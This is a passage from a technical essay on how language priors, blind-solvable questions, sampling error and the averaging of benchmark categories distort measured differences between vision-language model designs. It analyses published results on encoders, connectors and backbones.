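The shuffling test by Madaan and colleagues gives a much lower estimate of how well models can score from the question alone. When the three Cambrian-1 models were given the right question with a wrong image, their vote scored 12.19 points above the random condition on TextVQA. The 8B model scored 9%, close to the 8.09% of the question-only network from 2019. Such low scores would be surprising if the prompt had included words read from the right photograph. Misleading text in the wrong photograph could also have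 lowered the scores, but the 2019 network scored about as low without any photograph. The study of 70 encoders by Yang and colleagues also suggests a low estimate, since the TextVQA score with their lowest-ranked encoder fell to 9.2, far below 42.

Most TextVQA questions therefore can't be answered without the image, at least by models of that generation. (Qwen3-VL 8B, from late 2025, reached 24% with the wrong image.) The apparent language bias was largely due to information from the image that reached the backbone by another route. That doesn't explain the blind score on GQA, where the prompt contains only the question and an instruction to answer in a word or phrase. Many GQA questions, such as "Is it overcast?", allow only two sensible answers, and the models could also learn which answers are usual because they had trained on GQA questions. Madaan and colleagues found that the text-only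 gain was more than twice as large on GQA as on TextVQA.

*Cobra* (2024), which describes VLMs built on the language model Mamba, reports that LLaVA's default prompt for TextVQA also includes recognized text, placed after the question. Moving this text in front of the question raised the accuracy of every Cobra model by more than 10%. With the text in its default position, most of the models scored lower than they did with no recognized text. *Cobra* attributes this to the way Mamba processes a sequence, so other backbones may react less strongly. Still, changing the prompt while keeping the same encoder and image can evidently matter about as much as replacing SAM with CLIP, which made a difference of 13 points in Tong and colleagues' experiment.

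## How blind-solvable questions change the measured differences between designs

Blind-solvable questions can distort the score differences that a design-space study measures. They make vision encoders look more alike than they are, and they give VLMs with stronger language backbones extra points unrelated to vision. Averaging over benchmarks has a separate effect that is easy to mistake for a language prior.

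### A simple model of a benchmark score

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's questions is blind-solvable and that a VLM gets a fraction t of these right from the text. The other questions require the image, and the VLM gets a fraction v of them right. Its score is then

S = b·t + (1 − b)·v

This formula is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies, but it is enough to show both distortions.

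If two VLMs share a backbone and differ only in their encoder, we can assume for now that they have the same t. The difference between their scores is

S1 − S2 = (1 − b)(v1 − v2)

Say that half the questions are blind-solvable and the backbone gets 80% of those right. With encoder A the VLM gets 60% of the remaining questions right, and with encoder B it gets 50%:

encoder A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

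encoder B: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

A ten-point difference in visual accuracy has become a five-point difference in score. Encoder A still ranks first because shrinking the difference doesn't change its sign.

If the backbones differ as well, the formula has a second term:

S1 − S2 = b(t1 − t2) + (1 − b)(v1 − v2)

Two backbones might both answer 60% of the visual questions correctly with encoder A, but 90% and 70% of the blind-solvable ones. If half the questions are blind-solvable, they score 75% and 65% overall, although they use the image equally well. If the stronger backbone is then paired with a worse encoder, B, and its accuracy on visual questions falls to 50%, it still scores 70% and ranks above the weaker backbone with encoder A. In general, a VLM with worse vision (VLM 1) outranks one with better vision (VLM 2) when b(t1 − t2) is larger than (1 − b)(v2 − v1), where b is the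 share of questions that are blind-solvable, t is accuracy on those questions, and v is accuracy on the visual ones. A better backbone may also raise v by making better use of the visual tokens, and that part of its gain is not inflation.

*DatBench* also argues that the language backbone's influence masks improvements in the encoder or connector, and that VLMs with more capable language models look better because they guess more accurately.

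Blind scores give a rough idea of how large b is in practice. Without the image, a model has to guess on the visual questions, where it gets a fraction g right:

blind score = b·t + (1 − b)·g

The recent language models in *MMGist* scored 66.7% on AI2D from the text alone. With four options, g is about 0.25, so b is at least 0.56, and it would be higher if the models got some blind-solvable questions wrong. On MMMU, where g is about 0.22, their score of 51.2% gives a b of at least 0.37. Benchmarks of this kind could therefore realistically be about half blind-solvable, at least with a strong backbone. *DatBench* removed 72% of the questions in its "General" category as blind-solvable. At that share, a ten-point difference on the questions that need the image would shrink to 2.8 points over the whole category. For open-ended questions, however, *DatBench* removed any that even one of its 27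 models answered correctly without the image, so the share for a typical model is lower.

Subtracting the blind score from the normal score gives the vision-blind gap:

S − blind score = (1 − b)(v − g)

The gap is small when b is large or when v is close to g, so the small gap on MathVista in the Cambrian-1 audit could have come from either or both.

### When the encoder changes how the backbone uses text

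Two VLMs that start from the same backbone may not end up with the same t, because training also changes the backbone's weights. If the encoder is poor, the visual tokens do little to help predict the answer, and training can reduce the loss mainly by strengthening the model's use of patterns in the text. A VLM with a poor encoder could then become better at blind-solvable questions than one with a good encoder.

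In the example, suppose that t is 86% with encoder B and still 80% with encoder A. Encoder B's score rises to 68%, and encoder A's lead falls from five points to two. If t reaches 92% with encoder B, encoder B scores 71% and overtakes encoder A. Blind-solvable questions can therefore reverse the order of two encoders even on one benchmark with one backbone, but only if t differs between the encoders.

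Visual tokens from a poor encoder might instead make the backbone fail questions it would have answered correctly from the text alone. Then t would be lower with the poor encoder, and the score difference would be larger than the simple formula predicts.

The evidence that training can make a VLM neglect images is indirect. In some training runs, Brown and colleagues used only text for the first 25–75% of training but kept the total number of image-text examples the same. Delaying the images clearly lowered the average score on visual questions. They connect this drop with "vision laziness", which Han and colleagues had observed in models after text-only training. How well a model uses images thus seems to depend on what it learned earlier, but this experiment changed when the images were introduced, not the quality of the encoder. A direct test would compare the blind scores of all the variants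 in a design-space study. An average over 23 encoders, like the one in the Cambrian-1 audit, can't show whether t differed among them.

### When a smaller difference is lost in sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked, and a different selection would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

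SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

MMMU has 900 questions and CV-Bench has 2,638. For scores of 35% and 55%, which are typical of the Cambrian-1 encoder comparison, this gives

MMMU: √(0.35 × 0.65 / 900) = 1.6 points

CV-Bench: √(0.55 × 0.45 / 2,638) = 1.0 point

The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, √(SE1² + SE2²), because both scores are uncertain. It is 2.2 points on MMMU and 1.4 on CV-Bench. By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to be about twice its standard error, or 4.4 points on MMMU and 2.7 on CV-Bench, before we can rule out chance. If 37% of MMMU questions are blind-solvable, as estimated above, two encoders would have to differ by about seven points on the visual questions to produce a 4.4-point difference in score. Few pairs of reasonable encoders are likely to differ that much on college exam questions.

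When half the questions are blind-solvable, the measured difference between two encoders is half as large. A researcher can compensate by adding questions, but would need about four times as many to detect the same visual difference, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of questions.

A cheaper remedy, which Miller recommends, is to compare the two models question by question. Models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, so part of the uncertainty cancels out:

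SE(paired) = √( SE1² + SE2² − 2r·SE1·SE2 )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on the individual questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference on MMMU falls from 4.4 points to 3.1. The method is especially useful when there are many blind-solvable questions. If two VLMs with the same backbone give the same answers to all of these, the questions drop out of the comparison and add no noise. For encoders A and B on a benchmark of 900 questions, assuming that their results on the visual questions are otherwise unrelated:

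| Questions and method | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half blind-solvable, comparing total scores | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Half blind-solvable, comparing question by question | 5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| All require the image, comparing total scores | 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

Pairing recovers some of the lost sensitivity but not all of it, since only 450 questions provide any information about the encoders.

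Most papers publish only total scores, so their readers have to use the less sensitive method. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. If models choose their answers partly at random, their answers to the same question also vary between repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, and that averaging repeated answers makes much smaller differences detectable. None of these methods accounts for differences between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the same design more than once.

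### SAM and CLIP on the same benchmarks

Tong and colleagues published scores for each encoder and benchmark, so we can check whether encoder differences are smaller on benchmarks where text is more useful. SAM and OpenAI's CLIP are a good pair to compare because SAM scores much lower. These scores come from the version of the experiment without the first training stage. CV-Bench has one part on counting and position (2D) and one on depth and distance (3D).

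| Benchmark | SAM (ViT-L) | OpenAI CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 34.50 | 34.50 | 0.0 |
| MathVista | 25.10 | 27.80 | 2.7 |
| ScienceQA | 65.49 | 69.87 | 4.4 |
| AI2D | 53.92 | 59.82 | 5.9 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 50.50 | 57.40 | 6.9 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 35.65 | 56.44 | 20.8 |
| GQA | 39.85 | 62.26 | 22.4 |
| SEED | 36.34 | 59.85 | 23.5 |
| MMBench | 20.34 | 61.45 | 41.1 |

A researcher who used only MMMU would conclude that the two encoders are equally good, but CLIP's score on MMBench is three times SAM's. The exact tie on MMMU is partly luck, since with a standard error of 2.2 points the real difference could be a few points. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because the four knowledge benchmarks, on which removing the images lowered the scores of Cambrian-1's models by less than five points on average, have the four smallest differences between SAM and CLIP of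 all 16 benchmarks.

Blind-solvable questions explain only part of this pattern. The SAM model seems to be nearly blind, judging by its 50.50% on CV-Bench 3D, where tossing a coin would give 50%. If we treat its 53.92% on AI2D as a blind score, we can estimate how well the CLIP model does on the AI2D questions that require the image. Assuming that the backbone gets every blind-solvable question right, b is 0.39, and CLIP's 5.9-point lead corresponds to a lead of

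5.9 / (1 − 0.39) = 9.6 points

on the visual questions. If the backbone gets only 80% of the blind-solvable questions right, b is 0.53 and the lead is about 12 points. Both estimates are far below the 41 points on MMBench. The main reason for the small difference on AI2D is probably that even the CLIP model was poor at reading science diagrams, so there was little visual ability to compare. The same seems to be true of CV-Bench 3D, where CLIP scored only seven points more than a coin toss.

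A benchmark with many blind-solvable questions can still distinguish between encoders if their scores differ enough on the other questions. GQA, for example, had high blind scores in the Cambrian-1 audit, yet SAM and CLIP differ by 22 points on it.

### How much of a backbone's lead survives a poor encoder

To see the inflation from a stronger backbone, we need to compare the same encoders with different backbones, as Yang and colleagues did. One of the worst encoders they tested was a small version of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

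| Backbone | Encoder | ScienceQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | OpenAI CLIP | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 | DINO (ViT-S/16) | 62.2 | 27.0 |
| SmolLM2 | OpenAI CLIP | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| SmolLM2 | DINO (ViT-S/16) | 54.8 | 28.2 |

On ScienceQA, Qwen3 beat SmolLM2 by 8.1 points with CLIP and by 7.4 points with DINO. It kept about nine tenths of its lead even though DINO provides very little useful information. The term b(t1 − t2) predicts this because it doesn't depend on the encoder. Replacing CLIP with DINO lowered the score by only 2.4 points with Qwen3 and 1.7 with SmolLM2.

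On MMBench, replacing CLIP with DINO lowered the score by 35.5 points with Qwen3 and by 28.9 points with the other backbone. Qwen3 was 5.4 points ahead with CLIP and 1.2 points behind with DINO, which suggests that any advantage it has there depends on good visual information. The comparison between backbones is less certain because Yang and colleagues apparently used only 259 questions, since all the MMBench scores are whole multiples of 1/259. With that many questions, the standard error of a difference is about four points.

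A design-space study that changes only the encoder avoids this inflation, except for any caused by a change in t. The inflation matters when a study compares complete VLMs, or takes a higher average score as evidence that a better backbone improves visual understanding.

### Which benchmarks decide the average

A study that averages over many benchmarks gives each the same weight, but they don't all have the same influence on the ranking. For B benchmarks and a fixed backbone, the difference between two encoders' averages is

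(1/B) × Σ (1 − b_k)(v1_k − v2_k)

where k runs over the benchmarks. A benchmark with mostly blind-solvable questions adds almost the same number to every encoder's total and hardly affects the order. The benchmarks on which encoders differ most decide the ranking, whether or not they test what the researcher cares about.

In the Cambrian-1 comparison, the benchmarks with the most influence are those about reading text and charts. Tong and colleagues ranked nine language-supervised encoders, meaning encoders trained on pictures with text, and added DINOv2 to see where it would stand. The encoders' weights stayed frozen in this comparison. Four of the ten show how the places change from one category to another:

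| Encoder | Overall | General | Knowledge | OCR and chart | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-XXL | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| EVA-CLIP-02 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| DINOv2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

DINOv2 is last overall but fifth on the vision-centric benchmarks. ConvNeXt-XXL is second overall even though it ranks sixth and eighth in two of the four categories. Across these ten encoders, the rank correlation with the overall order (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.94 for OCR and chart, and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the other three categories. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects how well the encoders support reading.

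DINOv2's fifth place is less impressive given its higher image resolution. It received images at 518 by 518 pixels, while OpenAI's CLIP received them at 336 by 336, and Tong and colleagues found that higher resolution helps on vision-centric benchmarks. The rank also doesn't show how close the scores are, and the vision-centric category includes MMVP, a very small benchmark.

The same imbalance appears when researchers switch off encoders inside a finished model. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) replaced the output of some encoders in multi-encoder VLMs with zeros. When only one of the five encoders in Eagle-X5 7B remained active, the overall score fell from 64.93 to 46.45. About three quarters of that loss came from the OCR and chart score, which fell from 66.60 to 10.68, while each of the other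 categories lost between 4.7 and 7.1 points. Much of the drop in the OCR and chart score may be an artifact of using zeros. In a related model with one active encoder, TextVQA fell to 10.67 when zeros replaced the other encoders' output, but stayed at 65.96 when the mean of that output replaced it.

Wang and colleagues measure an encoder's contribution as the fraction of its score that the full model loses without that encoder. They found low fractions on general and knowledge benchmarks and conclude that the encoders are largely interchangeable there. Blind-solvable questions would also lower this measure. In the earlier example, a fall in visual accuracy from 60% to 50% is a 17% loss on the questions that require the image, but the total score falls only from 70 to 65, a 7% loss. This can't fully explain their results, because Eagle-X5's knowledge score fell by 13% with a single encoder,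 more than its general or vision-centric score did.

### Why CLIP beats DINOv2

Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 shows why it is important to separate category weighting from language priors. In one of Tong and colleagues' experiments, both encoders received 336 by 336 pixel images, and training also updated the encoders' weights. The CLIP model averaged 52.90 over the 16 benchmarks and the DINOv2 model 43.26. Because each of the four categories has four benchmarks, each category contributes a quarter of its own gap to the overall gap. As in the original averages, the MME score is divided by 20 to match the scale of the other scores.

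| Category | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gap | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.4 | 60.7 | 6.7 | 1.68 |
| Knowledge | 48.5 | 46.1 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| OCR and chart | 45.5 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 6.70 |
| Vision-centric | 50.2 | 47.5 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| All | 52.90 | 43.26 | 9.64 | 9.64 |

The four OCR and chart benchmarks account for about 70% of CLIP's lead over DINOv2. Without them, the lead would fall from 9.6 points to 3.9. On OCRBench, CLIP scored 40.20 and DINOv2 scored 3.40.

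These results don't support the claim that CLIP wins because the benchmarks reward language more than vision. Both models have the same backbone, so a language prior can favor one of them only if training made it rely on text more than the other. CLIP's lead is also small on the knowledge benchmarks, where text helps most. Even if blind-solvable questions had halved the knowledge gap, the true gap would be about five points, still far less than the 27-point gap in reading. On TextVQA, the real difference in reading ability is probably larger than the measured 14 points because the prompt includes recognized text.

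The 2.7-point gap on the vision-centric benchmarks may be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, estimated from the sizes of the four benchmarks and comparing only total scores, and more than half of that uncertainty comes from MMVP. The two models tied on MMVP, and DINOv2 was 0.24 points ahead on CV-Bench 3D. CLIP's 9.6-point lead is therefore little help in choosing an encoder for images without text.

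Tong and colleagues suspect that CLIP reads text better than DINOv2 because its training pictures contain far more text. CLIP also had more training examples, about 400 million against DINOv2's 142 million. Finding out how much of the lead comes from the captions requires retraining both kinds of encoder on the same pictures.

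## Which design conclusions depend on the choice of benchmark

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders on the same images to find out whether CLIP's lead comes from its captions or its larger training set. Conclusions about other parts of a VLM also need checking by benchmark category, because they too usually rest on an average over many benchmarks.

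### CLIP and DINO trained on the same pictures

Several earlier design-space studies, including *Prismatic VLMs*, *MM1* (2024) and *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), found CLIP and its variants to be the best encoders. But these comparisons typically used released encoders, and CLIP's training set can be 100 times as large as DINO's. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture from scratch on the same 10 million captioned pictures, for 20 epochs each. Only CLIP received the captions. The two were about equally good at recognizing everyday categories. A simple classifier trained on their features scored 65.8% on ImageNet with CLIP and 66.4% with DINO. But CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% to 54.1%).

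Liu and colleagues then built each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested the models on VMCBench, a set of 20 existing datasets converted to multiple choice. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2-7B as the backbone.

| Category | CLIP with Vicuna | DINO with Vicuna | CLIP with Qwen2 | DINO with Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.23 | 46.20 | 57.90 | 54.02 |
| Reasoning | 41.17 | 41.50 | 47.74 | 47.56 |
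| Documents and charts | 33.15 | 33.07 | 40.62 | 39.86 |
| OCR | 47.50 | 40.00 | 51.40 | 47.59 |
| Average | 41.44 | 40.71 | 49.69 | 47.72 |

With Vicuna, CLIP leads by only 0.7 points on average, and almost all of this comes from the OCR tests (OCRVQA and TextVQA). Captions therefore seem to help an encoder with text in images even when the training pictures are the same. A small test of the encoders alone, with no language backbone or benchmark questions, supports this. Liu and colleagues made images that each showed a different letter or digit, and measured how similar the encoders' feature vectors were. The average similarity was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters better.

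The tie on documents and charts is odd, since those also contain text. But both encoders processed images at only 224 by 224 pixels, and a score of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Probably neither model could read documents well enough for the captions to make a difference.

The result also depends on the backbone. With Qwen2, CLIP's lead on the OCR tests falls to 3.8 points, and it gains a 3.9-point lead on general questions. Tests with Vicuna alone would suggest that captions help with reading and little else. Liu and colleagues report that DINO is slightly better on vision-centric tests, but they don't give an average for these. They chose each model's best checkpoint using the same validation questions they report scores on, so small differences are not very reliable.

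### Which categories need the image

Brown and colleagues, who trained every part of their models from scratch, report scores in the four categories of *Cambrian-1*. For a *blank-image control*, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone on text alone, then replaced every image with zeros during both instruction tuning and testing. This model was tuned on a large set of visual questions without any images, so its scores can reflect statistical shortcuts as well as knowledge. The table compares it with a model that used real images and the same total computation.

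| Category | Real images | Blank images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 55.2 | 33.4 | 21.8 |
| Knowledge | 36.0 | 31.3 | 4.7 |
| OCR and chart | 37.0 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Vision-centric | 45.6 | 43.5 | 2.1 |

The four OCR and chart tests need the image, since their scores average only 3.7 when the images are blank. The TextVQA score therefore can't be above about 15, which is further evidence that its 40% blind score in the Cambrian-1 audit came from recognized text in the prompt.

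The vision-centric tests show the smallest difference, although they are supposed to test perception. This doesn't mean that their questions can be answered from text, because in two of the four tests, MMVP (scored here by single questions) and CV-Bench 3D, random guessing scores 50%, and these small models did little better. Even with more training, the 1.7B model scored only between 44% and 59% on CV-Bench 3D. A category in which models barely exceed their blind scores is not very useful for comparing how well different designs perceive images. It is more informative for stronger models, such as the 4B model with the longest training, which averaged 57.0.

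The number of questions also limits which differences between designs a benchmark can detect. If we compare total scores, the difference between two models' vision-centric averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only differences above about 2.7 points are hard to attribute to chance. The standard error is about half as large for OCR and chart tests. An effect that appears on OCR and chart tests but not on vision-centric tests may therefore just be harder to detect on the vision-centric tests.

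### Updating or freezing the encoder

During instruction tuning, developers can update the vision encoder's weights or keep them frozen. Karamcheti and colleagues had advised against updating them because it made their models worse. Tong and colleagues tried both options with a range of encoders and the same training data, and found instead that updating the encoder improved every benchmark category except knowledge, where the change was marginal. They suspect that the knowledge scores hardly changed because those benchmarks depend mostly on the language model, and because of the mix of instruction data.

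A comparison by Brown and colleagues gives figures for the same choice. They pretrained an encoder in the style of CLIP, then trained it together with a 1.7B backbone or left it frozen:

| Category | Updated | Frozen | Gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 59.4 | 56.5 | 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 40.3 | 40.0 | 0.3 |
| OCR and chart | 40.3 | 36.6 | 3.7 |
| Vision-centric | 50.2 | 48.8 | 1.4 |

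Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in models with a different backbone and far more training. Here it holds clearly on reading tasks, which require the image. The gain on vision-centric tasks has the same sign but is no larger than its standard error.

Questions answerable without the image could explain why updating the encoder shows no clear gain on knowledge benchmarks. If half of the knowledge questions are answerable this way, and updating helps on the other half as much as it does on general questions, the expected gain is about 1.5 points. The measured gain is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.9. A researcher who tested only on knowledge benchmarks would have concluded that freezing the encoder makes no difference, and would have frozen it to save compute.

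Freezing also affects the comparison between encoders. Tong and colleagues found that updating encoders trained only on images especially improves their results on vision-centric tests, though they still struggle with reading text. When trained on 5 million instruction examples with the encoder's weights updated, their DINOv2 model closed the gap to CLIP on vision-centric tests and narrowed it on knowledge tests. A ranking of frozen encoders may therefore underestimate DINOv2 for tasks that don't require reading text in images.

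### Connectors and combinations of encoders

Tong and colleagues also combined several encoders in one model and concluded that adding DINOv2 to encoders trained with captions helps, particularly on vision-centric tests. Their scores only weakly support this. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt-XXL left the overall average at 54.5, while the vision-centric average rose by one point and the OCR and chart average fell by one. Both changes are small enough to be noise. If they are real, whether DINOv2 is worth adding to this combination depends on which category matters more.

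To combine encoders with different resolutions, Tong and colleagues designed a connector called the Spatial Vision Aggregator (SVA). It starts from a grid of L × L learned vectors, called queries. The query at row i and column j collects features only from the matching region of each encoder's output. If encoder k has a feature map m_k times as fine as the grid in each direction, the query draws on m_k² of its features. With q for the query and K and V for the keys and values computed from all the features in its region, the updated query is

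q* = softmax( q·Kᵀ / √C ) V

where C is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the matches between query and keys into weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. The full SVA repeats this step inside the language backbone, which gives the backbone several chances to collect detail from the original features. An older type of connector, the resampler, also uses learned queries, but each of its queries can draw on features from anywhere in the image.

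Tong and colleagues compared the connectors using the same four encoders and a Vicuna backbone. Their simplest alternative joins the encoders' feature vectors end to end.

| Category | Joined features | Resampler | SVA, outside the backbone only | Full SVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.2 | 63.1 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Knowledge | 48.9 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| OCR and chart | 50.1 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 55.5 |
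| Vision-centric | 52.6 | 42.6 | 52.6 | 53.2 |

The full SVA beats the resampler in every category, by 3.2 points on knowledge, 5.4 on general questions, 10.6 on vision-centric tests and 28.4 on OCR and charts. The last three categories show that the resampler loses a great deal of detail, but on knowledge tests alone it would look like a reasonable way to save visual tokens. The loss is clear even without the OCR and chart tests, since the vision-centric difference is also far too large to be chance.

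The SVA beats joined features by 5.4 points on OCR and chart tests but by only 0.6 on vision-centric tests. Without the SVA's extra steps inside the backbone, the vision-centric scores are identical. The published results therefore give little reason to prefer the more complicated connector for images without text. Tong and colleagues also used only OCR and chart scores to study the number of SVA layers and query groups, so those experiments can't show what helps with counting or depth.

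A second experiment reduced CLIP's 576 visual tokens to 36. The SVA was again best in every category. It beat a plain network applied to a shrunken feature map by 3.2 points on vision-centric tests and by 0.7 on knowledge tests. C-Abstractor, another connector that preserves the image's layout, did better than the plain network on general and vision-centric tests but worse on knowledge and reading. Which of those two ranks higher therefore depends on the categories in the average, although they differ by at most two points.

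### The size of the language backbone

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of a larger backbone by running all three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a family of VLMs, on four benchmarks with and without vision.

On MMMU, the blind score rose more with a larger backbone than with the images added. The 7B version, for example, scored 42.8 without the images and 49.4 with them. Both the larger backbone and the visual input helped on CV-Bench and on VideoMME, which asks about videos. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and layouts in videos of rooms, blind scores stayed flat as the backbone grew, and the gains came from the visual input.

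The MMMU result agrees with what Madaan and colleagues found by swapping images, but their three Cambrian-1 models had backbones from different families. LLaVA-OneVision makes it more likely that size is responsible. The flat blind scores on VSI-Bench suggest that general knowledge helps little there, but they don't rule out statistical shortcuts.

We can check whether a larger backbone also helps on tests that need the image by comparing two models that Brown, Hoang and colleagues trained from scratch with encoders of the same size. The model with the 4B backbone used slightly less total computation than the one with the 1.7B backbone. The last column shows the gain from the same change in backbone in models without an encoder.

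| Category | 1.7B with encoder | 4B with encoder | Gain | Gain without an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60.6 | 63.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Knowledge | 41.3 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| OCR and chart | 42.5 | 45.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Vision-centric | 51.2 | 53.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

With either design, a larger backbone improves scores most on knowledge tests. But it also improves reading scores by about three points, and a model given only the text of the reading questions gets almost none of them right. So a larger backbone does help a model use images, though a knowledge benchmark would overstate the benefit.

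Whether the backbone matters more than the encoder also depends on the test. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, replacing DINO with CLIP in the model that combines DINO and Vicuna raises the general score by 0.03 points, while replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 raises it by 7.8. On the OCR tests, the same changes raise the score by 7.5 and 7.6 points. Even the OCR tests probably favor the backbone, because a better language model can rule out more implausible options without reading the text in the image. Testing all four models without images would show how much of the gain came from ruling out options this way.

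### Whether the encoder needs pretraining

Most VLMs use an encoder that somebody has already trained, which makes comparisons with other designs unfair unless researchers count the cost of that training. Brown, Hoang and colleagues compare designs at equal *lifetime compute*, the sum of the computation in every training stage that produces the model:

C_lifetime = Σ C_s, where s runs over the stages

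The training budgets exclude instruction tuning, which is the same for every model. A design that spends 15% of its budget on pretraining the encoder has 85% left for training on images and text together.

With this rule, they found that an encoder trained from scratch with the backbone does about as well as a pretrained one. The scores below are for a 1.7B backbone, and pretraining, where there was any, used 15% of the budget.

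| Encoder pretraining | General | Knowledge | OCR and chart | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 49.0 |
| Matching pictures and captions (MetaCLIP) | 59.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| Images alone (WebSSL) | 60.6 | 41.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 49.3 |
| Writing captions (Cap) | 58.6 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Writing captions, partly in parallel (CapPa) | 58.7 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 50.1 | 47.2 |

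The encoder without pretraining nearly ties with WebSSL overall because it is 3.6 points ahead on reading tests and 4.4 points behind on vision-centric ones. The vision-centric tests alone would suggest that the published conclusion is wrong and that pretraining on images is worthwhile.

That result is fragile, however. Much of WebSSL's vision-centric score comes from CV-Bench 3D, where it reached 65.2%. When Brown, Hoang and colleagues doubled the share of the budget for pretraining, the WebSSL model scored 49.8% on the same test, which is about chance. Less joint training may explain part of the 15-point drop, but a drop that large looks more like an ability that some training runs acquire and others do not. With the 4B backbone, the encoder without pretraining led in every category, including vision-centric tests (54.0 against 48.1 to 49.8). Pretraining used a larger share of the budget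 in that experiment, about 27%, which probably put the pretrained encoders at a disadvantage.

In the same table, MetaCLIP, trained with captions, and WebSSL, trained on the same pictures without them, differ by only half a point on OCR and charts. With the 4B backbone, WebSSL is 1.2 points ahead. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, measured a 7.5-point advantage for captions, but their encoders had seen 10 million pictures. The encoders in the table had far more pretraining and then continued to learn with the backbone on captioned images. Captions in pretraining may matter less for reading when an encoder can still learn to read during joint training.

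Developers often don't have to pretrain the encoder themselves, so Brown, Hoang and colleagues also ran a comparison that held joint training fixed and didn't count pretraining. Longer pretraining with MetaCLIP raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the average on the 16 benchmarks fell from 43.2 to 41.6. The OCR and chart score also fell slightly, from 36.6 to 35.0, so longer pretraining didn't help on questions that need the image either. The vision-centric scores add little evidence because they were all between 43.6 and 46.0, close to the 43.5 that the model scored with blank images.

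All of these encoders were pretrained on the same images used in the joint training, so the results don't show that a released encoder trained on additional data, such as SigLIP, is useless.

### Whether a model needs an encoder at all

The table shows how far Brown, Hoang and colleagues' encoder-free models fell behind those with an encoder at several compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The models in the last row were made by adding vision to a language model already trained on text, which is how many developers build VLMs.

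| Backbone and lifetime compute | General | Knowledge | OCR and chart | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 2.6 × 10²¹ | 6.5 | 0.7 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.7B, 1.3 × 10²² | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 4B, 5.8 × 10²¹ | 5.7 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| 4B, 2.9 × 10²² | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B, text first, 1.56 × 10²² | 9.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 8.8 |

The encoder leads in every category at each of these budgets. On vision-centric tests, three of the five leads are small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are not, and it would be surprising for all five to favor the same design if there were no real difference. The conclusion therefore holds on these tests, though a study using only these tests could easily have missed it. A study using only knowledge tests at the smallest budget would not have detected a difference.

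At equal compute, encoder-free models with the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters added to the backbone averaged 38.6 to 38.8, against 39.0 for the plain encoder-free model and 44.4 with an encoder. What did help was adding the same number of parameters inside the backbone but reserving them for visual tokens. In the simplest version, selected layers compute

h′ = h + F(N(h)) + m·ΔF(N(h))

Here h is a token's vector, N rescales it, F is the part of the layer that all tokens share, and ΔF is the new part. The factor m is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for text. With these additions in the first eight of the 28 layers, the model averaged 45.0, slightly more than with an encoder. In the last eight layers they did not help, and the average was 35.1. Early placement scored higher in all four categories. The difference was 5.3 points on knowledge, 7.1 on vision-centric tests and 12.7 on OCR and charts.

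The reading deficit also depends on image resolution. In one comparison, an encoder-free model that processed its patches with a small four-layer network matched the encoder-based model's average of 40.2 and nearly matched its OCR and chart score (26.7 versus 26.9). But the encoder-free model received images of 640 by 640 pixels, while the encoder-based model received 224 by 224. When both trained on small images, the encoder-based model was far ahead. The plain encoder-free model scored only 17.5 on OCR and charts, but the vision-centric scores of all four designs in the comparison were between 44.2 and 45.2, so that category didn't show the difference in reading ability.

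### The disagreement with Shukor and colleagues

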